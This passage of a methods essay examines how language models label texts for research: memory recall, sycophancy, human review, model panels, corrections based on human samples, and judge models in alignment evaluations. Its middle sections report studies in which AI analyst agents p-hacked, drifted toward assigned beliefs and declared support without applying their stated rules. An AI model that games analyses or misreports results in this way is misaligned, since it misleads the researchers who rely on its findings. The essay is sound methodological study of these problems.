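Overall ratings may be more vulnerable than factual labels. Gemini 3.8 Flash never filled in a celebrity's occupation, age or country. But when it rated job applicants' suitability for leadership from notes that mentioned only their hobbies, a famous name raised the average rating by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Scoring a state's power requires a similarly broad judgement.

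The easiest test of the Narrow Corridor scores would be to delete the book's title and authors from the prompts and keep the rubric. If the scores changed, naming the book and its authors had affected them, but unchanged scores would not rule out that the models had recognised the theory from its two axes.

A stronger test would disguise the cases. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a study of models that trade shares, presents the same market data in four versions: with real names and dates, with only names hidden, with only dates hidden, and with both hidden. A researcher could do the same with the lists of events. With both hidden, Britain in the 1830s would become "Country K" in "decade 5". Comparing the four versions would help show whether the country's name or the date prompts the model to recall a verdict.

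Hiding the country's name may not be enough, since a model could easily recognise a country that emancipated Catholics in one year and abolished slavery four years later. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) describes a way to disguise texts about companies. A model replaces the identifying details, and a second step tests whether the company is still identifiable. If it is, the model paraphrases the text and the test is repeated, for up to three rounds.

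However, disguising the country can also remove information the model needs. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that placeholders severely disrupted a task in which models had to combine information from several sources. If the scores for Country K differed from those for Britain, the reason might be that the model lost useful information, rather than that it could no longer rely on a remembered verdict about Britain. Historians could score the same disguised lists to provide a baseline.

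Songhori also proposes giving the models counterfactual histories. In one version of the 1830s, the government might crush the reform movement, and society's score should then fall. Wang and Song's models followed the text whenever it contradicted their memory, so a model could pass this test and still fill gaps in the text from memory. A second version should therefore list no important events. Under the scoring prompt, a period with little real change should produce changes near zero. A model that still raised both scores for Britain would probably be drawing on memory of the real decade.

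Researchers could test whether the models tend to confirm whatever theory they are given by having them score the same events with a rival theory's rubric. The prompt would name the rival theory, which would have to make different predictions for some of the twelve countries. If the models' placements matched each theory's predictions when they used its rubric, the results would give little reason to prefer either theory. Both rubrics would have to measure the same things, because theories that define "state power" differently can both be right about where a country belongs.

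### Telling a coder the hypothesis

Models may be sycophantic when they code texts, because developers train them partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. *PARROT* (2025), a benchmark for sycophancy, summarises work by Sharma and colleagues on about 15,000 such pairs. Matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's probability of being chosen by about 6%. Training that rewards preferred answers could therefore teach a model to agree with the user.

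No published experiment appears to have compared how two models label the same texts when only one is told the hypothesis. The closest test is in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), in which judge models scored other models' descriptions of short clips and the researchers compared the scores with published human results. An audit then found that the judges' prompt had included the human average for each clip. The paper says that this raised the judges' scores and made the comparison partly circular, so it also reports results from judges that were not given the averages.

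Sycophancy is also hard to identify in ordinary research. *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026) found that models coding interviews at health clinics stuck too closely to the examples in the prompt, emphasised what the clinics did well and underreported their problems. The researchers attributed the reliance on examples to sycophancy, so they asked each question once with examples and once without. But Mishra and colleagues' tests with relabelled examples suggest that models can copy examples without being sycophantic. The emphasis on the clinics' strengths could likewise reflect a general tendency to write positively.

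Even an honest coder could confirm a hypothesis included in the prompt. *BASIL* (2025) points out that when a user states a view, a model may change its answer because the statement is useful evidence. Suppose a researcher tells the model that 40% of Party A's speeches and 20% of Party B's are hostile to immigration. When the wording of a speech favours neither reading, a model that trusts the researcher and reports probabilities should give it a 0.4 chance of being hostile if it comes from Party A and 0.2 if it comes from Party B.

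With 100 ambiguous speeches from each party, the estimated totals would be 40 and 20. The researcher would find the gap they had described, even though none of it came from the speeches. The coder would have made the best use of the available information, but the researcher would have counted their own belief as new evidence. This is a good reason to leave the expected result out of the prompt, even if the model is not sycophantic.

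Asking the model to explain its labels is only a partial check. According to *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), reasoning reduces sycophancy but can also mask it. The study's annotators looked for where a model's reasoning turned towards the user's mistaken view, for example by giving some evidence too much weight. Such an explanation can look reasonable to a researcher who shares that view.

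### AI analysts with opinions

Researchers have tested the effect of a stated belief more directly with AI agents that analyse data. These agents receive a dataset and a hypothesis, write and run code, and report whether the data support it.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had four language models analyze three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and whether people who watch more television news have more coherent political views. They fixed the quantity to estimate but let the language models choose how to prepare the data and which statistical model to use.

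Each agent's prompt gave it one of five personas. One prompt was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible and one described it as plausible. A fourth told the agent to look for supporting results within conventional practice, and a fifth encouraged a p-hacking-style search. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed an audit by another AI system.

The last persona, which was instructed to find support for the hypothesis, reported it more often than the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on television news and 66 on programming. These gaps mainly measure the effect of that instruction, since the two personas that only had opposite expectations differed modestly. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs whose prompts encouraged p-hacking and about a fifth of the sceptical and neutral runs, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. In pilot runs, some agents also recalled the published findings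 on referees instead of analysing the data, and a coding model might similarly recall a theory's standard case.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found a larger effect from beliefs alone. They told agents to analyse the data rigorously but gave each one of two opposing views on one of four questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The experiment had 160 runs, with 20 agents for each view on each question. Each agent tried ten analyses in each of ten rounds, saw the results along the way, and then chose one of the 100 analyses to report.

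On immigration, the average estimates from agents with opposing views differed by 0.020. Human research teams with opposing views had differed by 0.028 on the same data, so the agents reproduced about 72% of that gap. A gap of 0.008 remained even after the researchers shuffled the data to break any link between immigration and attitudes to welfare.

The full record of each run shows that agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round, and that their results gradually diverged as they decided what to try next. For example, two agents got almost identical negative estimates. The agent with anti-immigration views treated its estimate as a consistent pattern, while the one with pro-immigration views suspected that differences between countries had distorted its estimate, so it changed its method. At the end, agents also tended to report analyses that suited their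 beliefs.

Little of this was visible in the final reports. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of them. In a sample of 40 reports, at least two of the three human reviewers found none in 78%, though the reviewers often disagreed.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) studied the same immigration question with newer models and got a different result. They ran two agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each under every prompt. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy changed some of their methods but left their average estimates almost unchanged. The small rise in verdicts supporting the hypothesis could easily have been due to chance.

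Differences in design could explain the apparent conflict between the two studies. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, which should produce a bigger difference than comparing one belief with none. Their agents also had to choose a single result after ten rounds of searching. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run, so a preference for one convenient estimate would hardly show. The agents also ran on different models. A belief probably does the most harm when an agent can see its results, keep searching and report only one of them.

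In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code declared support for the hypothesis in 10% of its runs, but in 90% when explicitly told to select results that fit the hypothesis, although its estimates barely changed. The same instruction raised Codex's share only from 15% to 25%.

The researchers argue that Claude Code changed its verdicts mainly by leaving out the rule for what would count as support. Their figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Eighteen of the 20 runs declared support, including at least ten of the 12 whose plans had no rule and at least six of the eight whose plans had one. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, so many agents that wrote a rule apparently did not apply it openly.

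### What carries over to coding

None of these agents was coding texts, so we cannot use the 66-point gap between personas to estimate how many labels would change if a coding model were told the hypothesis. A coding model usually labels one text at a time and never sees whether the groups differ, so it has much less opportunity to search for a result. It could still favour the hypothesis if the prompt stated the expected difference and each text named the speaker's party.

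The closer parallel is with the person or agent in charge of the whole study, who writes the codebook and decides whether to revise it after seeing the results. If Songhori had wanted Zambia below the corridor, a stricter definition of state power might have put it there. Instead, Songhori reported the miss, and had chosen the V-Dem indicators before looking at the correlations.

Randomly assigning party names to speeches, as the Austrian experiment did with statements, would also be a useful check. Any consistent gap between the parties must then come from the names or from how the researcher chose the codebook.

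Another experiment is closer to coding because the model had to interpret fixed results and could not run a new analysis. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) collected 480 reports on four sets of invented results. A judge model found that the reports misrepresented the evidence 97% of the time when they told the model to be brutally critical of a real effect, and 100% of the time when they told it to look for anything meaningful in a study too small to settle the question.

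In most of the latter cases, however, the model was too confident that there was no effect, which would not support a user hoping to find one. When the apparent effect had another clear explanation in the data, the model represented the evidence correctly in all 120 reports, whatever the instruction. Pressure from a prompt can therefore distort a judgement without confirming the user's theory, and clear evidence can protect against such distortion.

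### When a theory belongs in the codebook

A codebook should contain some theory, because researchers need one to decide that state power includes tax collection, or that a threat from rising seas counts as a security issue. Camuffo and colleagues argue that these standards come from the researcher's construct and rubric, and that the model is an instrument for applying them. Recall and sycophancy complicate that picture, but applying a theory's definitions is still different from assuming that its predictions are true.

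A theory can supply the definitions and still fail the test. The Narrow Corridor rubric says what a strong state is, but not whether Zambia has one. The value of a successful prediction then depends on how likely the same result would have been if the theory were wrong:

strength of the evidence = probability of the result if the theory is right ÷ probability of the result if the theory is wrong

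Suppose the expected placements have a 90% chance of appearing if the theory is right. If models would produce them from memory 80% of the time even if the theory were wrong, the placements are only 1.1 times as likely if it is right as if it is wrong, so they are almost worthless as evidence. If disguising the cases reduced the 80% to 20%, the ratio would be 4.5. I invented these numbers to illustrate why the same eleven successes would be much stronger evidence if the models had not known which countries they were scoring.

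The same reasoning applies to revising the codebook. A researcher may find that the codebook has no rule for whether a colonial administration counts as part of the state, and add one. That is legitimate if the rule follows from the definition and applies to every country, but much less convincing if the researcher adds it after seeing that Zambia is in the wrong place, and applies it because it moves Zambia.

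Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend that researchers report how they developed the final prompt, what they changed during testing, how the changes affected the output, and any revisions to the codebook. They acknowledge that this does not prevent prompt-hacking. Ordinary preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis in advance, does not prevent it either, because anyone can run a released model repeatedly before registering the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) makes this point and proposes committing to an analysis with a model that doesn't exist yet.

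## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

Preregistration limits what researchers can choose after seeing the results, but it doesn't make the labels more accurate. To catch or correct labeling errors, researchers can have people review the labels, compare several models, adjust the estimates with a sample of human labels, or report a range instead of a single figure.

### People who review the model's labels

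*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara 2025) tested whether having a person check every label catches a model's mistakes. Crowd workers coded 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the pandemic, using a codebook of 20 labels such as "not wanting to get the virus". Some workers saw only the excerpt, while others also saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted on the screen. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with Llama 3.1 70B and with conversations from Boston. The published version lists 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations, while the preprint lists 410 annotators.

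GPT-4's suggestions saved no time. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds per annotation without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though the increase may be due to an extra question that asked workers to rate the suggestions. Workers who saw the suggestions felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task better, but they failed the comprehension checks about as often as unaided workers did.

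GPT-4's suggestions strongly affected the labels workers chose. When a label counted only if at least three of five workers chose it, unaided workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. Workers who saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87% of them. Unaided workers applied the label "basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, while workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text applied it to 19. An analyst using the second set of labels would conclude that a rare reason for getting vaccinated was one of the more common ones.

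Some of these changes may have been improvements. Unaided workers often disagreed with one another, and the study had no expert labels to show who was right. But a label a worker approved after seeing the model's answer is much weaker evidence than one the worker chose independently.

People's judgements stay close to the first answer they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), a small early study, found that experts are susceptible too. Four policy experts each coded one interview about AI policy in India on their own and another with GPT-4's suggestions. Their average agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them.

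Choi and colleagues also report that the suggestions made the experts 133.5% faster. That figure excludes one expert who was interrupted during both tasks and worked more slowly with the suggestions. Including that expert reduces the gain to about 64%. With so few people, neither figure is a reliable estimate of how much time other experts would save.

In an earlier stage of the study, the experts had worked in pairs to draw up their own lists of topics. The pair who saw GPT-4's suggestions settled on 12 topics, and the pair who did not see them settled on 27. GPT-4's list omitted policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping in the final list. Reviewers can easily reject a bad category, but they are less likely to notice one that the model left out.

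How well people review labels also depends on how much work a correction takes. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked data that an AI system had extracted from emissions tables, a task with objectively right answers. They corrected fewer errors when they had to supply the right answer for each error they marked. People with a favourable view of AI also missed more errors, while those with a negative view were more likely to change answers that were already right.

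### How reviewed labels flatter the model

Anchoring also undermines the usual test of a model. Suppose a model's labels match those of independent coders on 70 of 100 texts. If the coders instead review the model's labels and accept 20 of the 30 they would otherwise have disagreed with, its measured accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, even though only the coders' labels have changed.

Schroeder and colleagues measured how much a model's score rises when it is tested against labels from workers who have seen model suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. For one label, about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

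Highlighting GPT-4's labels also makes agreement among the reviewers misleading. All five workers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided and on 38% when the labels were already highlighted. A researcher who saw only the second figure might conclude that the codebook was clear, even though the workers agreed partly because they had all seen the same suggestions.

Human review can still catch obvious mistakes in a finished dataset. But the people who provide the reference labels should code the texts without seeing the model's answers. Since the model's suggestions saved the crowd workers no time, independent coding may take little more time than review.

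### Using several models

Comparing models can reduce human work by showing which texts people should check. Tavakoli and Zamani (*Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, 2025) sent labels for human review when a model's confidence was low or when models disagreed. In their study of search clarification, in which a search engine asks users what they meant, this made the labels more reliable and reduced human effort by up to 45%.

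Nakamura and colleagues recommend using disagreements between models to improve the codebook. Researchers first code a small random sample by hand, then run several models on more texts and read the texts on which the models disagree. They revise the codebook until clearer instructions no longer resolve the disagreements. Nakamura and colleagues advise dropping any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another, because its disagreements may only show that it can't follow the instructions.

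This procedure finds doubtful texts but not mistakes that all the models share. If every model wrongly counts campaign rallies as protests, the models will agree and no reviewer will see the error. Researchers still need to check a random sample of texts, including ones on which the models agree.

Taking a majority vote has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The study tested legal knowledge, and models might share fewer errors when they are given a text and a codebook. Researchers can't tell which model is best without an answer key, but voting doesn't replace the key, since the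 models agreed on so many of their mistakes.

Using more accurate models may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or base architecture. This may be partly because when accurate models are wrong, they tend to choose answers that are nearly right. A panel of the three best models could therefore be less independent than a panel of three mediocre ones.

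Economists can correct a flawed measurement with a second one, but only if the errors in the two are unrelated. Ludwig and colleagues consider using another prompt or model to get the second measurement, but reject the idea. They argue that labels from different prompts to the same model are surely correlated, and that different models have learned from much of the same text.

Using several models helps more against selective reporting. Baumann and colleagues found that requiring a result to hold under several configurations generally made it harder to produce a wrong conclusion on purpose. They recommend registering all configurations in advance and reporting the results from each. These steps wouldn't have helped in the study of replies to satirical news videos, where every combination of model and prompt produced a positive relationship that was not significant in the human labels.

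### Correcting the estimate with a human sample

To find out how far models depart from human coders as a group, researchers need human labels for a random sample of texts. They can then use the sample to correct an estimate for the whole collection:

corrected label = model label + (S ÷ p) × (human label − model label)

S is 1 if the researcher drew the text for human coding and 0 if not, and p is the chance of drawing it. Suppose a model labels 400 of 1,000 speeches hostile, and the researcher draws 100 at random for a person to code, so p is 0.1. The model's label stays the same for the 900 speeches that weren't drawn, where S is 0, and for the drawn speeches on which the person agrees with the model.

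If the model labels a sampled speech hostile (1) and the person labels it not hostile (0), the corrected label is 1 + 10 × (0 − 1), or −9. If the person finds hostility that the model missed, the corrected label is 10. The average is right because each sampled speech stands for ten in the collection, though these numbers make no sense as labels for single speeches. Suppose the person rejects ten of the model's hostile labels and adds two that it missed, which makes the human rate in the sample 8 percentage points lower than the model's. The net reduction of eight labels in the sample counts as 80 in the collection, so the corrected total is 400 − 80 = 320, and the estimate falls from 40% to 32%.

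The method works even if the model is inaccurate, as long as the researcher draws the sample at random and knows each text's chance of selection. The model's accuracy affects only the margin of error. In this example, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 6 points either way, compared with about 9 for an estimate based on the 100 human labels alone. If the model and the person had disagreed on 30 speeches instead of 12, with the same overall difference of 8 points, the margin would have been about 10, and the researcher would have done better to use the human labels alone.

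Keeping the model's probabilities instead of only its top label can help. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that this choice can affect the precision of corrected estimates. If a person judges that a speech is not hostile, a model that gave it a 0.6 chance of being hostile has made a smaller error than one that simply answered yes.

This correction also works for differential error. In the earlier example of two equally hostile parties, the model's errors created a false gap of 12 points. With human labels for a random 100 speeches from each party, the correction would remove that gap on average. But the margin of error on the corrected gap would be about 8 points, so a researcher would usually miss a real gap of 5 points.

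### When a small sample is enough

Ludwig and colleagues say that to rely on such estimates, researchers need a way of measuring the concept that they would trust if time and money were no obstacle, such as careful reading by experts. They must then apply it to a random sample. Without this sample, researchers can safely use a model's labels in any analysis only if the labels match the trusted measurement exactly, because any remaining errors could vary with other variables in the analysis.

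Their other condition is that the model must not have seen the test data in training. This matters mainly for prediction, such as using a bill's description to forecast whether the bill will pass. It matters less when researchers only want labels for a complete or randomly drawn collection of texts.

Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction on 10,000 bills from the US Congress that trained coders had already labelled by policy topic. They estimated how a bill's topic relates to characteristics such as its sponsor's party. In each of 1,000 rounds, they drew 5,000 bills and used a model's labels for all of them but human labels for only 250. To correct an estimate, they measured how the model's errors on those 250 bills varied with a characteristic such as party, and subtracted that from the relationship they had estimated using the model's labels.

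A 95% confidence interval should contain the right value, which here comes from the human labels, in about 95% of rounds. The table shows how often it did. The "bad case" is the 5th percentile across topics, sponsor characteristics and prompts.

| Model | Uncorrected: typical case | Uncorrected: bad case | Corrected: typical case | Corrected: bad case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 38% | 93% | 91% |
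| GPT-4o | 92% | 64% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 59% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% | 39% | 93% | 91% |

The correction made little difference in GPT-4o's typical case but a large difference in its bad cases, which researchers can't recognise without human labels. Corrected estimates were also closer to the right value, on average, than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with 125 labels. The crowd workers in the New York study took about 35 minutes to code 20 excerpts, and at that pace one person could code 125 in under four hours. Experts reading longer texts would need more time.

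Researchers can also use the sample to choose the model and prompt with the least bias in the relationship they are studying. This is a better criterion than F1, which has poorly predicted how closely findings from a model's labels match those from human labels.

The correction removes systematic differences between prompts, so every corrected estimate targets the same value. Ludwig and colleagues argue that this also protects against searching for a convenient prompt. The protection is partial because each corrected estimate still contains some random error. A researcher who tries 50 prompts and reports the most convenient result can still mislead readers.

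### Twenty-one remedies compared

Baumann and colleagues tested the correction under harder conditions, as part of a comparison of 21 remedies on the 37 tasks for which they had measured the risk of a wrong conclusion. They chose texts for human coding at random, by the model's low confidence, or with a program that predicts the model's errors. They then used the human labels alone, mixed them with the model's labels, or used them for a statistical correction. When they mixed or corrected labels, they picked the model at random, picked it by its performance on the human-coded sample, or always used GPT-4o.

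Simply replacing some of the model's labels with human ones did not prevent false differences. The analysis still found a difference in 30% to 38% of cases where the reference labels showed none. This is unsurprising, because 100 human labels barely change a dataset of several thousand texts.

Using 100 human labels alone reduced the rate to about 10%. One of the corrections, confidence-driven inference, reduced it to the expected 5% with as few as 100 human labels. This method has people code more of the texts that the model is likely to get wrong, and adjusts the weight given to the model's labels.

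Correcting the estimates greatly increased the share of real effects that were missed, by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing the labels. Baumann and colleagues describe this as an unavoidable statistical trade-off, and the example of the two parties shows why. A corrected estimate has a margin of error that accounts for labeling errors, and with 100 human labels that margin is often wider than the effect. The uncorrected analysis detects more real differences partly because it treats thousands of flawed labels as exact.

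Baumann and colleagues correctly emphasise that 100 human labels prevent false differences better than 100,000 model labels do. But a low rate of false differences means little on its own, because even random labels produced them only 8% of the time. The overall risk is a fairer measure. With 1,000 human labels and no model, it was about 20%, which was lower on average than with any remedy that used a model's labels and well below the 31% to 50% for models with no remedy.

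The other choices made less difference. The three ways of choosing texts gave similar results. Selecting the model that did best on the human-labeled sample lowered the risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o. When researchers had very few human labels, adding labels from a strong model reduced the overall risk.

The conclusion that human labels alone work best conflicts with Ludwig and colleagues' results and with *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025). That study compared two corrections on four datasets of short texts in English or German. On average, both brought estimates closer to the reference than a small number of expert labels did. Design-based supervised learning, which Baumann and colleagues also tested, usually did better than the other correction, but its results varied more between datasets.

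The studies measured success differently. Ludwig and colleagues measured how close the estimates were to the reference, as did the benchmark, while Baumann and colleagues counted conclusions about statistical significance, which can change even when an estimate barely moves. Baumann and colleagues also included tasks on which models were often wrong, whereas the topic of a bill is usually easy to recognise from its description. A correction based on poor labels can give a less precise estimate than using no model at all.

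A researcher can use the same random sample to calculate a margin of error for the human labels alone and another for the corrected estimate. They can then choose the method with the smaller margin, provided they do so before looking at the estimates. This way, they don't have to decide in advance which study is the better guide.

### Ranges for ambiguous texts

These corrections assume that every text has one right label. When the codebook allows two readings, Nakamura and colleagues suggest leaving the question open and calculating "ambiguity-aware bounds":

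lowest share = clear positives ÷ all texts

highest share = (clear positives + ambiguous texts) ÷ all texts

If 300 of 1,000 texts clearly belong to a category and another 100 are ambiguous, the category's share is between 30% and 40%. It is 30% if none of the ambiguous texts belong and 40% if all of them do.

To decide which texts are ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues propose having people judge a random sample and using disagreement among several models as a guess for the rest. They correct that guess with the same formula as before, using judgements of ambiguity in place of the labels. The range becomes wider than necessary if people call a clear text ambiguous, and may become too narrow if they miss an ambiguous one. The researchers therefore advise counting a text as ambiguous whenever another label would be defensible.

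The bounds are most useful for comparing groups. If between 30% and 40% of Party A's speeches are hostile and between 45% and 50% of Party B's are, Party B is more hostile by 5 to 20 percentage points, however the ambiguous speeches are resolved. If Party B's range is instead 35% to 45%, Party A could be more hostile by up to 5 points or Party B by up to 15, so we can't tell from the labels which party is more hostile.

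The drawback is that some studies will have no clear result. We can estimate roughly how often from the agreement rates in the 14 studies that Nakamura and colleagues recoded. Their three coders disagreed on 2 of 100 texts for negative campaigning, but on 70 of 100 for emotive rhetoric. If all 70 texts were ambiguous, the range for emotive rhetoric would be 70 points wide, and the codebook would need more work before anyone used the labels. Some of the disagreements may have been careless mistakes, so the real range could be narrower.

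The basic version of the bounds also assumes that the labels for clear texts are right, so the range does not account for mistakes that the models and human coders share.

### What the corrections aim at

Human coders make mistakes too, and a correction based on their labels will carry those mistakes into the estimate. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) offers a partial solution. Two coders label every text in the sample, and an expert decides the final label for some of them. The correction is then applied twice, first using the expert's decisions to adjust the coders' labels, and then using those adjusted labels to adjust the model's.

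The expert can concentrate on texts the coders disagree on, but must also check some they agree on, or the coders' shared mistakes would go unnoticed. In tests on simulated data and Wikipedia comments, this method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's decisions, as long as the coders' labels contained useful information.

Chew and Williams define the right label for a subjective task as the one the expert procedure would assign, which may not be objectively true. All the corrections have this limit, because they move the estimate towards the reading of whoever provides the reference labels. Even the bounds depend on people's judgement of which texts are ambiguous.

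Suppose a codebook limits protest to dissent, and a model follows it exactly, labelling 300 of 1,000 news reports as protests. The human coders also count rallies for a candidate. In a random sample of 100 reports, they accept all the model's protests and add three rallies. Correcting the model's estimate with their labels raises it from 30% to 33%, with a margin of error of about 3 points, and moves it further from the share of reports that fit the codebook's definition.

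Ludwig and colleagues also discuss researchers who avoid human labels by defining the concept as whatever a particular model returns for a particular prompt. This makes the model's labels correct by definition, but changing the model or prompt changes the concept. Ludwig and colleagues recommend comparing the model's labels with experts' labels and studying where they differ, which can help researchers work out what they meant to measure.

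In the protest example, that comparison would identify the three rallies, and checking them against the codebook would show that the coders had made the mistake. Researchers could also test the coders directly, as they test models with swapped labels, by changing a definition and seeing whether the coders' labels change with it.

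## How should alignment research check the labels its models assign?

Alignment research studies whether AI models behave as people intend. To measure how often a model flatters or deceives its users, researchers collect many of its answers and label each one. People rarely have time to read them all, so a judge model often labels them. Labelling answers as "sycophantic" or "politically biased" raises the same problems as labelling speeches as "hostile".

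In October 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released a tool called Petri that automates most of this work. A researcher describes a scenario, an auditor model acts it out with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. The first trial tested 14 models in 111 scenarios. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so the wording of the judge's definitions can affect how safe a new model appears.

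### Who decides what political bias is?

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from a charged liberal wording to a charged conservative one. After studying its models' answers, OpenAI settled on five forms of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that, and refusing to answer without a good reason. GPT-5 thinking then scored each answer from 0 to 1.

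Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two responses in each pair were equally helpful, for example in their depth and evidence. It also recorded whether the responses acknowledged opposing views and whether the tested model refused.

The same model can score differently under these definitions. A model that gave both sides equally detailed answers but stated its own opinion in each could do well on Anthropic's main measure and badly on OpenAI's. Anthropic acknowledges that other measures of political bias might show quite different results.

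| Evaluation | Who defined the category | Grader | Check reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias (OpenAI) | OpenAI | GPT-5 thinking | Comparison with OpenAI's own reference answers |
| Political even-handedness (Anthropic) | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two other models as graders, and a figure for agreement among people in a similar evaluation |
| Petri (Anthropic) | Anthropic | A judge model | Advice to read the transcripts as well as the scores |

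In both political evaluations, the developer wrote the definition and used one of its own models to grade its models' answers. This doesn't prove the results are biased. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%) slightly higher for even-handedness than Claude Opus 4.1 (95%) or itself (94%).

Anthropic also had other models grade a subsample. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs and with Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar evaluation agreed on only 85%. These figures suggest the models are more consistent than people, but they don't measure how often a model's label matches a person's.

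The 92% also includes agreement by chance. The six tested models had an average even-handedness score of about 90%. Two graders who each labeled 90% of pairs even-handed at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²), so the real graders' 92% is a little over halfway between chance and perfect agreement. This is a rough estimate, because the subsample may have contained a different share of even-handed pairs.

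OpenAI also applied its grader to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias. If the true rate is close to that, a random sample of 1,000 responses will probably contain no biased ones, and reviewers will learn nothing from it about how many the grader misses. A sample with more political conversations would be much more useful, as long as the researchers know each response's chance of selection.

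### What counts as sycophancy?

Petri's definition of sycophancy covers both putting agreement with the user above accuracy and giving excessive praise, so a single score can combine two different faults. For example, a user might say that a new diet cures migraines because three friends felt better on it. One model might flatter the user but correct the mistake, replying, "What a brilliant experiment! But three people can't show that." Another might confirm the mistake without flattery, replying, "Yes, that shows it works."

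*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agreement sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery that protects the user's self-image, from perspective sycophancy, which is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint. It notes that other researchers define sycophancy as matching the user's beliefs at the expense of truth, or count hedging and vague suggestions as sycophancy.

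Their experiment shows how much can depend on the choice. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions. The researchers then had models answer requests for personal advice with and without information about each student. They measured agreement sycophancy by having a judge model label whether each answer indicated any wrongdoing by the person asking. When the models had a memory profile of the student, agreement sycophancy rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but did not change significantly for GPT-5.1.

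The measure of perspective sycophancy was the students' own ratings of how far political explanations reflected their views. These ratings rose only when the model could accurately infer a student's politics, by about 0.25 to 0.5 on a four-point scale. Personal context therefore makes several models more sycophantic under the first definition, but under the second its effect depends on what the model has learned about the user.

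The judge's question about wrongdoing doesn't cover whether the person asking for advice actually did something wrong, so an honest answer to someone who did nothing wrong will count as agreement. Comparing answers to the same dilemma with and without context reduces this problem, but a high rate of agreement alone would not show that a model was flattering anyone.

Balani and Panda provide a more direct comparison because their judge applied three labels to the same 480 reports, which were written under prompts ranging from neutral to strongly critical or positive.

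| Label | What it records | Reports with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Silver-lined | The report is more positive than the evidence supports | 5 (1%) |
| Factual shift | The report's conclusion about the evidence is wrong | 88 (18%) |
| Tone-only shift | The conclusion is right but the tone is too positive or negative | 199 (41%) |

(The last two totals are sums over the study's 16 combinations of prompt and data.)

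A paper about sycophancy could report any of these figures, depending on which label it used. The gap was largest for a study with enough data to show there was no effect. When the prompt asked for the strongest positive case, none of the 30 reports got the conclusion wrong, but the tone shifted in 90% of them.

Counting hedges would have been even more misleading. Reports on a study too small to settle the question averaged 1.6 hedging words under the positive prompt and 6.8 under the neutral prompt. The judge found a factual error in all 30 positive-prompt reports but in only one neutral-prompt report. Hedging was the accurate response to such weak evidence, so a researcher who treated it as sycophancy would have ranked the two prompts in the wrong order.

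The judge seems to have applied the "tone-only" label more broadly than its definition allows. The label requires a correct conclusion, but when the prompt demanded brutal criticism of a real effect, the judge gave it to all 30 reports and also marked 29 of them as factually wrong. Across the experiment, at least 81 of the 199 reports labelled "tone-only" also had a factual error. The judge's instructions allowed both labels at once, so the problem may lie more in the codebook than in the judge. If the label excluded reports with factual errors, the tone-only rate would be at most 25%.

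### A false gap between two models

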